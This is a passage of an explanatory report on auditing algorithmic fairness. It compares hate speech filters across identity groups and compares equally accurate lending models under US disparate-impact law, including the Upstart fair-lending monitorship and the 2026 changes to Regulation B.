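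Better records can also help in criminal justice. Singh and Castillo report that labelling many more prisoners' outcomes with their program, instead of relying on proxies or outdated data, made their recidivism models more accurate and reduced gaps in error rates between groups. But a second prediction target helps expose a bias only if it doesn't share that bias. A model that predicts arrests and one that predicts convictions might agree closely about a neighbourhood because heavy policing there increases both.

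## Hate speech filters that judge the same post differently

Social media platforms use hate speech filters to choose which posts to remove, hide or send to a human reviewer. Each company decides for itself what counts as hate, so the filters are built to detect different things. An outsider can usually submit sentences to a filter and see how it classifies them, but cannot retrain it or see its training data. When two filters disagree, the cause could be a stereotype, a stricter policy or chance, and an auditor has only the classifications as evidence.

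### Seven systems and 125 groups

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems. Two were moderation endpoints, services that OpenAI and Mistral built specifically for filtering. Four were general-purpose language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The last was Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity.

Each hostile test sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, such as "are ruining our country". Most also ended with a call for exclusion or violence. The same 7,668 hostile sentences were used for every group, with only the group's name changed. The groups included religions, races, occupations and political camps, and some of the names were slurs. Positive and neutral sentences brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

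On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's endpoint gave the hostile sentences an average score of 0.943, while Perspective gave them 0.514. The scores for sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's endpoint to 0.943 with Mistral's.

Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation, race or gender, and most for groups defined by education, class or a shared interest, such as animal rights activists. The standard deviation was 0.194 for sexual orientation and 0.311 for interest groups. Part of this difference comes from the scale. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of $m$ can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. Sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82, so their maximum was 0.38, while interest groups averaged 0.50 and had a maximum of 0.50. The observed standard deviations are 51% and 62% of those maximums, a much smaller difference than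 between the raw figures.

The wording of the prompt doesn't explain why the language models disagree. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model gave nearly the same verdicts with every prompt.

The systems also scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members differently. Mistral's endpoint gave them an average score above 0.99, and OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's filter responds mainly to the group's name and OpenAI's to the sentiment of the sentence. A filter that responds to names may remove harmless posts about a group that is often a target of hate, and one that responds to sentiment may let through praise for the Klan or a friendly sentence containing a slur.

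### Separating strictness from unequal treatment

A strict filter gives high scores to hostile sentences about any group, but one that treats groups unequally might score "All Christians are ruining our country" differently from the same sentence about woke people. The table shows average scores for the full set of hostile sentences about each group.

| System | Woke people | Christians | Average of the two | Gap |
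|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.027 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.526 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.616 | 0.397 |

Comparing the scores in one column mixes strictness with unequal treatment. To separate them, split the score $s_{mg}$ that system $m$ gives to group $g$ into four parts:

$$s_{mg}=\mu+a_m+b_g+r_{mg}$$

$\mu$ is the average of all six scores, 0.70. A system's strictness, $a_m$, is its average minus $\mu$, which is +0.26 for Mistral's endpoint and −0.08 for OpenAI's. The group effect, $b_g$, is the part the systems share, +0.09 for Christians and −0.09 for woke people. The remainder, $r_{mg}$, is how far one system departs from that common pattern, and for OpenAI's endpoint and Christians it is +0.11, the largest among the three systems.

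Mistral's endpoint differs from the others mainly in strictness, and OpenAI's mainly in how it treats the two groups. But Mistral's gap may look small only because both of its scores are close to the maximum. To check this, we can convert each score $s$ to odds, $s/(1-s)$. The odds for Christians are about 2.0 times those for woke people with Mistral's endpoint, 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 6.1 times with OpenAI's endpoint. OpenAI's endpoint still has the largest gap, but Mistral's is now larger than GPT-4o's.

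The three systems also have an average gap of 0.18 in the same direction. Comparing the systems cannot show whether the gap is a justified distinction or a bias they share. Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining several models to reduce the variation between groups, but averaging these three would leave the 0.18 gap unchanged.

Scores from different kinds of system may also differ in meaning. An endpoint's score is its confidence that a sentence breaks a rule. GPT-4o rated each sentence from 1 (no hate speech) to 10 (extreme hate speech), so a middling GPT-4o score can mean moderate hate rather than doubt.

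Comparing decisions is therefore safer, but they can't be worked out from average scores. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the verdicts that OpenAI's endpoint flags anything scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629. If OpenAI's endpoint gives a set of sentences an average score of 0.417, it could have scored every sentence 0.417 and flagged them all, or scored half of them 0.80 and the other half 0.034 and flagged only the first half.

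An auditor can remove most of the difference in strictness by adjusting the thresholds until each system flags the same share of a common set of posts, much as Zhang and Chu did with their compressed model. Suppose every system then flags 70% of hostile sentences overall, but one flags 70% for each of two groups and another flags 90% for one group and 50% for the other. Strictness cannot explain that difference. This method works only for systems that report scores. Claude and GPT-4o gave yes-or-no verdicts as well as scores, and the score at which they switched from no to yes varied by group and was effectively zero for some slurs.

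### How much disagreement chance can produce

The seven systems differ in developer, data, definition and design. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) tested how much filters disagree when all of these are the same. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, they trained a public language model 40 times to detect toxic posts, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions with error rates close to that of the best filter they could find on a popular model-sharing site.

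These versions were not unanimous on 34% of test posts. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on only 8.3% of all posts, a self-consistency of about 92%, and on about 24% of the contested posts, roughly what a split of 30 versions to 5 would produce. Gomez and colleagues compare the 34% figure to judges who flip a coin in a third of their cases, but a typical contested case was far from a coin toss, as with the RisCanvi models. The seed could still determine whether a post was removed.

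The models also performed poorly on some of the test data, which researchers had designed to be difficult. The public reference filter was 83% accurate on posts from the dataset it was trained on, but only 58% to 68% accurate on the other three datasets. Even on the first dataset, the 35 versions disagreed on 29% of posts, so weak performance on unfamiliar data doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

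This experiment gives a rough baseline for commercial filters. If two of them disagree on 30% of similar posts, chance in training is unlikely to be the main reason, though it may fully explain a disagreement of 8%.

Chance affected some groups more than others. The versions disagreed on about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of sexist posts. Gomez and colleagues consider any such difference discriminatory, whatever its cause, because everyone is entitled to a decision based on rules. That is a strong claim because one group may have more borderline cases, as with the unequal burden in the COMPAS records.

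### Definitions, thresholds and human judgement

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the definitions behind several popular filters. OpenAI's definition names race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Perspective's definition covers negative or hateful comments that target someone "because of their identity", but doesn't list which identities count.

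OpenAI's list includes religion but not political opinion, so its definition protects Christians but not woke people. The large gap in the worked example may therefore be deliberate. Someone could still object to the policy, but treating the gap as evidence of a hidden stereotype would be a mistake. A gap between Christians and Muslims would be harder to defend, because the definition protects both.

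Thresholds are another source of disagreement. Most services report scores and let each platform decide which scores call for action and what action to take. One website may delete a post that scores 0.7 while another using the same filter sends it to a moderator. A comparison of filters at their default settings may therefore not reflect what users experience.

People also disagree about what is hateful. Gomez and colleagues found that their models disagreed more often on posts that had divided human annotators, even though the training data didn't record that division. But the models also disagreed on some posts where the annotators were unanimous, so human uncertainty accounts for only part of the models' disagreement.

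Annotators' disagreements can reflect stereotypes. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), 857 US adults rated eight social groups on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, then labelled 56 posts about those groups. Participants labelled more posts about a group as hate speech when they considered it more competent. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels and about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. The researchers chose posts that had divided earlier annotators, so the effect may be smaller on clear cases. Every filter trained on such labels could give less protection to a group that people consider less competent, and the filters might never disagree about it.

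### Harmless posts flagged and hateful posts missed

Labelled examples let an auditor check which filter is right, as well as whether filters differ. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services on four labelled datasets, sending more than five million queries in 2024. They distinguish over-moderation (flagging harmless posts) from under-moderation (missing hateful ones). The table shows results for one dataset of mostly explicit hate and one of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs.

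| Service | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed | Implicit: harmless flagged | Implicit: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Google's service was the strictest on both datasets. It missed fewer hateful posts than the others but flagged more harmless ones. On the explicit dataset, OpenAI's service made fewer errors of both kinds than Microsoft's, so strictness alone cannot explain the difference between their results.

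On ToxiGen, another of the datasets, Perspective flagged only 1% of the harmless posts but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Yet when the auditors compared scores without a threshold, a randomly chosen hateful post scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Perspective could often tell the posts apart, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones.

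The group results were more troubling. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 posts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless posts. One possible reason is that the service scores sixteen categories, including "religion & belief" and "health", and the auditors took the highest score among those they judged relevant to each dataset. If they included a topic category such as "religion & belief", the service would flag any post about religion. A platform that used the scores in the same way would still over-moderate, but the result wouldn't show that Google's model rates such posts as hateful.

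Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often flagged harmless posts because they contained words such as "gay" or "Jews". The services also wrongly flagged posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. These mistakes can silence the people the filter is meant to protect. The services often missed hateful posts that described a group without naming it or that used positive words.

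Error rates are accurate only if the labels are right. Two of the auditors reviewed about 2,000 of the apparent errors. They concluded that, depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the posts labeled harmless in this sample were hateful, and 7% to 12% of those labeled hateful were not. They were unsure about many others.

The choice of test posts can change which group's content a filter handles better. Shen and colleagues measured Perspective's F1 score, which is high only if a filter finds most hateful posts without flagging many harmless ones. It scored 0.80 on human-written posts about gay people and 0.76 on those about straight people. On text written by language models, the scores were 0.67 and 0.83.

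### Changing only the group

Posts about different groups may differ in length, tone and difficulty, and any of these can produce a gap in error rates. A swapped-identity test avoids this by changing only the group's name in a sentence. For example, the five commercial services gave "Being Muslim is fun" an average score of 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. Neither sentence is hateful, so the scores should be about the same, and this is clear without a label.

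Hartmann and colleagues ran this test on more than 25,000 pairs of short template sentences and about 9,000 pairs made from real posts. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the score with every service. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the umbrella term. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score. This could mean that the service is less likely to recognise hate against them, though it may look like favourable treatment.

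Google's service had flagged a large share of harmless posts about Muslims, but replacing a Christian term with a Muslim one made surprisingly little difference to its scores. Other words in those posts may have caused the errors, a possibility that the error rates alone would not have revealed.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, combined swapping with labels and read the models' reasons. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech filters, and filled in each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They tested four language models in September 2026.

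Their measure compares the errors for one group with the errors for the other six on the same template. If $e_{tg}$ is 1 when the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise, the excess error over $|T|$ templates is

$$\Delta_g=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{t}\Big(e_{tg}-\frac16\sum_{h\ne g}e_{th}\Big).$$

A template that the model misses only for women adds 1 to the sum for women. One that it misses for women and three other groups adds 0.5, and one that it misses for every group adds nothing. A model that misses many templates, but the same ones for every group, therefore has no excess error.

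| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess missed hate against women | Missed templates with contrasting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 8.3 points | 22 of 30 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 4.4 points | 9 of 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 1.6 points | 4 of 6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.6 points | 0 of 2 |

The most accurate model had the second-largest gap, and the least accurate one had the smallest. Choosing a model by overall accuracy would not have protected women from the problem.

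The last column counts templates where the model described the sentence about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status when it flagged the same sentence about another group. For example, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, but described the version about trans people as aversion to a group.

A model's stated reason may not be what led to its verdict. Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the standard given in the model's explanation. Knowing that standard is still useful, because a moderator who reads the explanation may accept it without knowing that the model would have reached the opposite verdict for another group.

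Some of these verdicts are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person whose sex is irrelevant, while "that trans person" draws attention to the trait. A threat against "that woman" may therefore be less likely to express hatred of a group, even though only one term has changed. This defence is weaker for "women like you", and it cannot explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

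Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition had a clearer effect on results for immigrants, because it lists national origin but not immigration status. Hy4's excess rate of missed hate against immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations cited the omission. A platform could try to fix these new errors by adding immigrants to the list, but the gap for women needs another remedy because the definition already lists sex.

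Some apparent gaps shrank when only the group named in the sentence changed. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On templates that were identical except for the group, the excess was only 3.6 points. Most of the original errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes for only some groups. Flagging those slurs is still a mistake, but a swap test isn't suited to finding it because a reclaimed slur has no exact equivalent for every other group.

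All four models also misclassified the same 26 sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced about three shared mistakes. Of the 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets outside HateCheck's protected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these sentences as not hateful, but the models apparently apply a broader definition of hate. Swapping the group named in a sentence would not settle which definition is right. The swap test would, however, expose a shared stereotype if all four models missed hateful sentences about women but caught the same sentences about everyone else. Comparing the models' verdicts would not expose it, because they would all agree.

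## Comparing equally accurate lending models to show that a disparity was avoidable

A lender can train many models on its own loan records, so it can find out whether it could have built a fairer one, unlike someone who compares two companies' hate speech filters from the outside. If one of these models predicts repayment as well as the current model but has a smaller gap between groups, the lender can no longer defend the larger gap as necessary for accuracy.

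A developer who chooses a model by accuracy alone leaves the gap between groups to chance, and may end up with one of the largest gaps among the equally accurate models. US credit law, as regulators read it when Black and colleagues were writing, prohibited disparities that a lender could reasonably avoid, so they concluded that a lender took a legal risk if it failed to use the least discriminatory of its equally accurate models. Federal regulators dropped that reading of the law in 2026, but the argument still matters for mortgages and under some state laws.

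### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of race or another protected trait, or a mere proxy for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient reason, whether or not anyone intended it. The main federal statutes for lenders are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers credit in general, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing and mortgages.

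Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by a civil rights law firm, describes three steps in a disparate-impact case:

1. The plaintiff shows that the model disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need.

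Comparisons between models matter most in the third step, and courts disagree about how well the alternative has to perform. Some say it must be "equally effective", although one court took this to mean comparable rather than identical. Under a 2013 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the alternative only has to be able to serve the lender's interests. In 2022, Relman Colfax knew of no case that settled the question for competing versions of a credit model.

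Suppose the current model's accuracy typically varies by about half a percentage point from one group of applicants to the next.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio of approval rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 42% | 0.84 | 90.0% |
| Alternative A | 50% | 44% | 0.88 | 90.0% |
| Alternative B | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 89.8% |
| Alternative C | 50% | 47% | 0.94 | 88.5% |

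Black and colleagues' argument applies directly to alternative A, which narrows the gap without reducing accuracy. Alternative B is harder to defend because the lender can point out that it is less accurate, though a plaintiff can reply that the difference is smaller than the normal variation in the model's accuracy. To defend alternative C, a plaintiff would have to argue that a smaller gap is worth a real loss of accuracy.

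Even alternative A may reject some people whom the current model would approve. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose work Black and colleagues discuss, argues that these people have not lost anything they were entitled to. No applicant has a right to a particular model when others are equally accurate, so switching models does not depart from any correct set of decisions.

### What the Upstart monitor compared

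Upstart runs a lending platform that sets interest rates and approves or rejects consumer loans for partner banks and investors. Its model uses applicants' education data as well as more traditional data. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders who use education data could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test its model and publish the results.

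Before testing began, Upstart changed how its model used educational information. According to the monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where one racial minority made up most of the students had the same average income as other colleges.

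To compare approvals, the monitor used the ratio in the invented table, which lenders call the adverse impact ratio:

$$\text{AIR}=\frac{\text{share of the protected group approved}}{\text{share of the comparison group approved}}$$

The monitor looked for alternatives if a group's ratio was below 0.90 and the disparity was unlikely to be due to chance. Only Black applicants met both conditions. The monitor had to estimate applicants' race, and its estimates were too unreliable to assess some groups, including Native Americans.

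It then searched for alternatives in four stages:

1. An optimisation program tried many combinations of the current model's variables, looking for ones that narrowed the gap without much loss of accuracy.
2. The monitor tuned the training settings and retrained the model.
3. It measured each new model's prediction error and the gaps between groups.
4. It ruled out models that performed meaningfully worse, created or worsened a significant gap for another group, or predicted risk much less accurately for one group than for another.

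Most candidate models either had too much error or didn't improve the approval ratio. The monitor focused on two that improved the ratio, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | improves | improves to at least 0.90 |
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
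| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The public report leaves out the approval rates and the details of the error measure, which combines the risks of default and early repayment. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the gap narrowed or how serious a 4.8-point increase is. The monitor said it would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already replaced the model under review. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart repeat the search on its newer models and adopt any alternative that passed.

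### Why Upstart and the monitor disagreed

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but refused to use the monitor's test of whether an alternative model performs well enough. The monitor had divided past borrowers into five batches, tested the current model on each batch after training it on the other four, and calculated the uncertainty in the model's average error. The standard error was 10 points, so the average would fall within 10 points of the estimate about 68% of the time. Model 2's average error was within that range, but Model 4's was not.

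Upstart compares two models on the same batches and looks directly at the difference. This is a much more sensitive test, because a batch that is hard to predict raises both models' errors. If $A$ and $B$ are the average errors of the alternative and the current model, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

If both averages have a standard error of 10 points and their correlation is 0.98, the variance of their difference is $100+100-196=4$, so its standard error is only 2 points. A difference of 4.8 points would be 2.4 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. So an alternative can be reliably worse than the current model and still fall well within the monitor's range.

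The monitor argued that Upstart accepts this much uncertainty whenever it deploys a model, so performance anywhere in the range must meet its needs. But an investor may tolerate the uncertainty of results that vary by 10 points in either direction and still object to a predictable loss of 5. A lender with less data would also have a wider range, and so would have to accept a larger drop in accuracy. Upstart's usual test with 15 batches would have narrowed the range to about 5 points, and Model 2 would still have fallen within it.

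The monitor had better evidence that small differences may not last. It trained two simpler models on loans made before December 2018, one designed to narrow the gap for Black borrowers. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. When the monitor split the later loans into five parts, the fairer model did better on two. But the later loans covered only one quarter, and the monitor had used data from that quarter and later to decide which variables to remove.

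The estimated 3.6% loss of profit is also uncertain, because the calculation treats the current model's predictions as the truth. Any disagreement with the current model therefore counts as an error, even when the alternative is right. The loan records also cover only people Upstart approved, so they can't be used to identify rejected applicants who would have repaid.

When the monitor considered only default, Model 2 predicted it as well as the current model did. Model 4 missed more people who defaulted but wrongly labelled fewer people who repaid. Adopting Model 4 would therefore have helped some reliable borrowers but also given more people loans they could not repay.

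Upstart and its partners had different financial reasons to care about accuracy. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either alternative model would have increased its immediate revenue, while its partners would have borne any losses. Upstart argued that it could not risk disappointing its partners, because its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

In its final report, the monitor warned that requiring equal performance would rule out almost every alternative. Developers tune the current model to do well on one measure, so a fairer model will often score slightly lower on that measure. The monitor said that a search that never leads to a change risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart said its own stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

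A more workable standard would be the drop in predictive performance that the lender accepts elsewhere. Some lenders keep using a model until its ability to separate good borrowers from bad has fallen by 5%. A lender with that policy could not easily claim that the same drop makes a fairer model unusable.

### How much a deliberate search gains

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) concluded, from theory and from experiments on three datasets, that models drawn at random from the Rashomon set (the set of similarly accurate models) were much less fair than the fairest model in it. A developer who simply picks any accurate model will therefore probably miss a much fairer one.

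They define a model by its yes-or-no decisions about a fixed group of $N$ people, so there are $2^N$ possible models. The most accurate one approves everyone whose probability of repaying, $p_i$, is above 0.5. Reversing its decision about person $i$ adds an expected

$$|2p_i-1|$$

errors. Rejecting someone with a 52% chance of repaying costs only 0.04 errors, while rejecting someone with a 95% chance costs 0.9. A search can therefore change many borderline decisions with little effect on accuracy.

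For two groups of equal size, a simple search for the smallest gap in approval rates would work like this:

1. Start with the decisions of the most accurate model.
2. List the rejected applicants in the group with the lower approval rate and the approved applicants in the other group.
3. Sort both lists together by how close each person's probability is to 0.5.
4. Reverse decisions in that order until the gap closes or the extra errors reach the tolerance.

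Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. The most accurate model approves 300 from group A and 220 from group B. Each group has 40 approved applicants with a 52% chance of repaying and 40 rejected applicants with a 48% chance, and everyone else's outcome is almost certain. The lender will accept 3.2 extra errors per 1,000 applicants, enough to reverse 80 of these borderline decisions.

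| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Expected extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 60% | 44% | 16 points | 0 |
| Typical random draw | 60% | 44% | 16 points | about 3 |
| Deliberate search | 52% | 52% | 0 points | 3.2 |

The random draw reverses about as many approvals as rejections in each group, so the changes cancel out. Fewer than one draw in 500 would narrow the gap by even four points. The deliberate search makes about the same number of changes, but all of them narrow the gap.

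This example also shows why a lender could not simply use the fairest model. That model approves people in group B who have a 48% chance of repaying and rejects people in group A who have a 52% chance. A model can do that only if its inputs include or reveal each person's group, and using race in this way would be disparate treatment. Dai and colleagues include the sensitive trait among their models' inputs, and they note that ordinary training might never produce some of the models in their set. Their comparison therefore shows how much improvement is possible in principle, which may be more than a lender can lawfully achieve.

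The monitor's method avoided this problem by changing only the variables and settings that applied to everyone. This restriction makes the search harder. Dai and colleagues cite an algorithm by Gillis and colleagues that finds the least discriminatory linear model, but they also cite a proof by Laufer and colleagues that finding the fairest model is computationally intractable in general. It is therefore easier for a lender to show that it found a better model than to show that none exists.

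The tolerance strongly affects what a search can find. Dai and colleagues found that the number of models in the set grows very quickly with the tolerance, and they advise a company to use the largest tolerance its business can accept. With enough data, however, the average model in their set loses all the accuracy that the tolerance allows. A lender that allows a one-point loss of accuracy should therefore be prepared to lose the full point.

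### Results that look fairer than they are

A lender that tries hundreds of models will find some that, by luck, look fairer on its test data than they are. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 8 points, and chance shifts each measured gap independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 5.5 points on average. With 1,000 such models it will be about 4.8 points, although none is any fairer. The lender can avoid this error by choosing a model on one set of applicants and measuring its gap on another. The unstable gaps in the RisCanvi study also suggest the need for this check.

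The lender has to leave the second set unused until it has chosen a model. If it tests another model on the same people each time one fails, it is again choosing by luck. Testing on applicants from a later period is better than testing on a random part of the old data, because it also shows whether the gap persists when economic conditions change. Dai and colleagues report that Laufer and colleagues also found problems with how well the results of such searches generalize to new people.

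The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of model. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. If it relaxes its standards and approves 90% and 80%, the ratio rises to 0.89, although the gap is still 10 points. But the disparity in rejection rates gets worse, because Black applicants go from being 1.2 times as likely as white applicants to be rejected to being twice as likely.

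Upstart adopted the monitor's limit of 0.90 for starting a search. Citing cost, it planned to use its newest search technique mainly for ratios below 0.80, and generally an older method for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor thought that if the newest technique worked, any group with a ratio below 0.90 should benefit from it.

A lender could also pass a test of approval rates by moving the disparity elsewhere. It might approve more Black applicants but charge them higher interest, so the monitor also compared interest rates and found gaps below its threshold for concern. Advertising is harder to check. If a lender advertises mainly to people it expects to approve, many people it would reject never apply, and its approval rates look more equal. The monitorship did not cover Upstart's marketing, and the final report warns lenders not to rely on tests of approvals alone.

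Black and colleagues describe a more deliberate kind of evasion. Models with different variables can make identical predictions, so a developer could search for one that leaves out race, postcodes and anything else that might look suspicious, but still rejects the same people. An auditor who reviews only the list of variables would approve it. Even a well-meant decision to remove a controversial variable may change nothing if other variables carry the same information.

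An auditor should ask for the models that a lender rejected as well as the one it chose. If the lender tried 500 equally accurate models and kept one with an unusually large disparity, the others show that the disparity was avoidable. If it kept the one with the smallest disparity, the others show how much of the apparent improvement could be luck.

### Federal and state law in December 2026

For nearly 50 years, Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections Regulation B* traces the test's removal to an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules, guidance and enforcement.

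The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its revision of Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The revised text says that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency made the changes it had proposed although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed them.

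Other agencies have also pulled back from disparate-impact liability. The National Apartment Association (NAA) reports in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programmes, in December 2025. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August.

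These changes affect unsecured personal loans, such as those on Upstart's platform, more than mortgages. KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* (2026) notes that the CFPB's rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so repealing HUD's rules would not by itself end them. Mortgage applicants can therefore still rely on the Act, but applicants for unsecured personal loans usually cannot.

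Courts have not yet decided whether the CFPB read ECOA correctly. On 27 May, two advocacy groups and two companies sued in Washington, DC, over the revised ECOA rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes industry work that includes helping lenders find and reduce bias in their models. One of the companies, BLDS, was part of the team that monitored Upstart. Both companies know the methods well but have a commercial interest in a rule that encourages lenders to test.

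Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. Its lawyers expect the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where they think the conservative majority may side with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that a second lawsuit began in Massachusetts on 29 October.

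State law is now more important for lenders. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general announced in September that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending. A national lender may therefore still need to look for alternatives, even for loans the CFPB no longer checks for disparate impact.

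Disparate treatment remains illegal everywhere, and comparing models can help detect it. Lawyers often define a close proxy as a variable that improves a model's predictions solely or largely because it correlates with a protected trait. If removing a variable narrows the gap between groups and barely affects accuracy, the lender has a reason to check whether that variable is a proxy. The comparison alone does not prove that it is one, because the variable could duplicate legitimate information that the model gets from other variables.

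The new Regulation B limits another remedy. During the monitorship, Upstart proposed a special purpose credit programme, which would have offered lower rates to applicants from disadvantaged groups. The monitor and the advocacy groups decided they were not in a position to endorse it. Such programmes were explicitly lawful at the time, but Rouzer reports that the 2026 rule bans certain types.

### The dispute over a duty to search

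Under the traditional three steps, the plaintiff has to produce the alternative model, which is almost impossible without the lender's data. Upstart was unusually open, but confidentiality protections still made testing much slower. If lenders have no duty to search for a fairer model, one may exist without anyone finding it.

In later legal work, which Dai and colleagues summarise, Black and colleagues argue that when many equally accurate models exist, a lender must check whether one of them would reduce a disparity before calling the disparity necessary. This would move the search for such a model from the third step of a case to the second. Patrice Ficklin, then a senior CFPB official, took a similar view in 2023, calling rigorous searches "a critical component of fair lending compliance management".

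The main legal objection is the CFPB's current position that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. If that is correct, ECOA doesn't require lenders to look for models with a smaller disparate impact. Lenders may also worry that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is itself intentional discrimination. Kim answers this worry for equally accurate models that don't use race to make decisions, but the argument is less persuasive if the lender gives up accuracy to narrow the gap.

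This approach also faces practical objections. A search has no clear end, since a lender can always try another combination of variables, and a plaintiff with more computing power might later find a model that the lender missed. Small lenders may not have enough data to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Regulators have never said how much accuracy a lender must be willing to lose, and Upstart and its monitor could not agree even with the same data and three years of discussion.

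Clear rules could answer most of the practical objections. A regulator could specify how extensive a search must be and require lenders to set their tolerance before they begin and to report the results on new applicants. A lender that followed these steps would not be liable merely because someone later found a better model.

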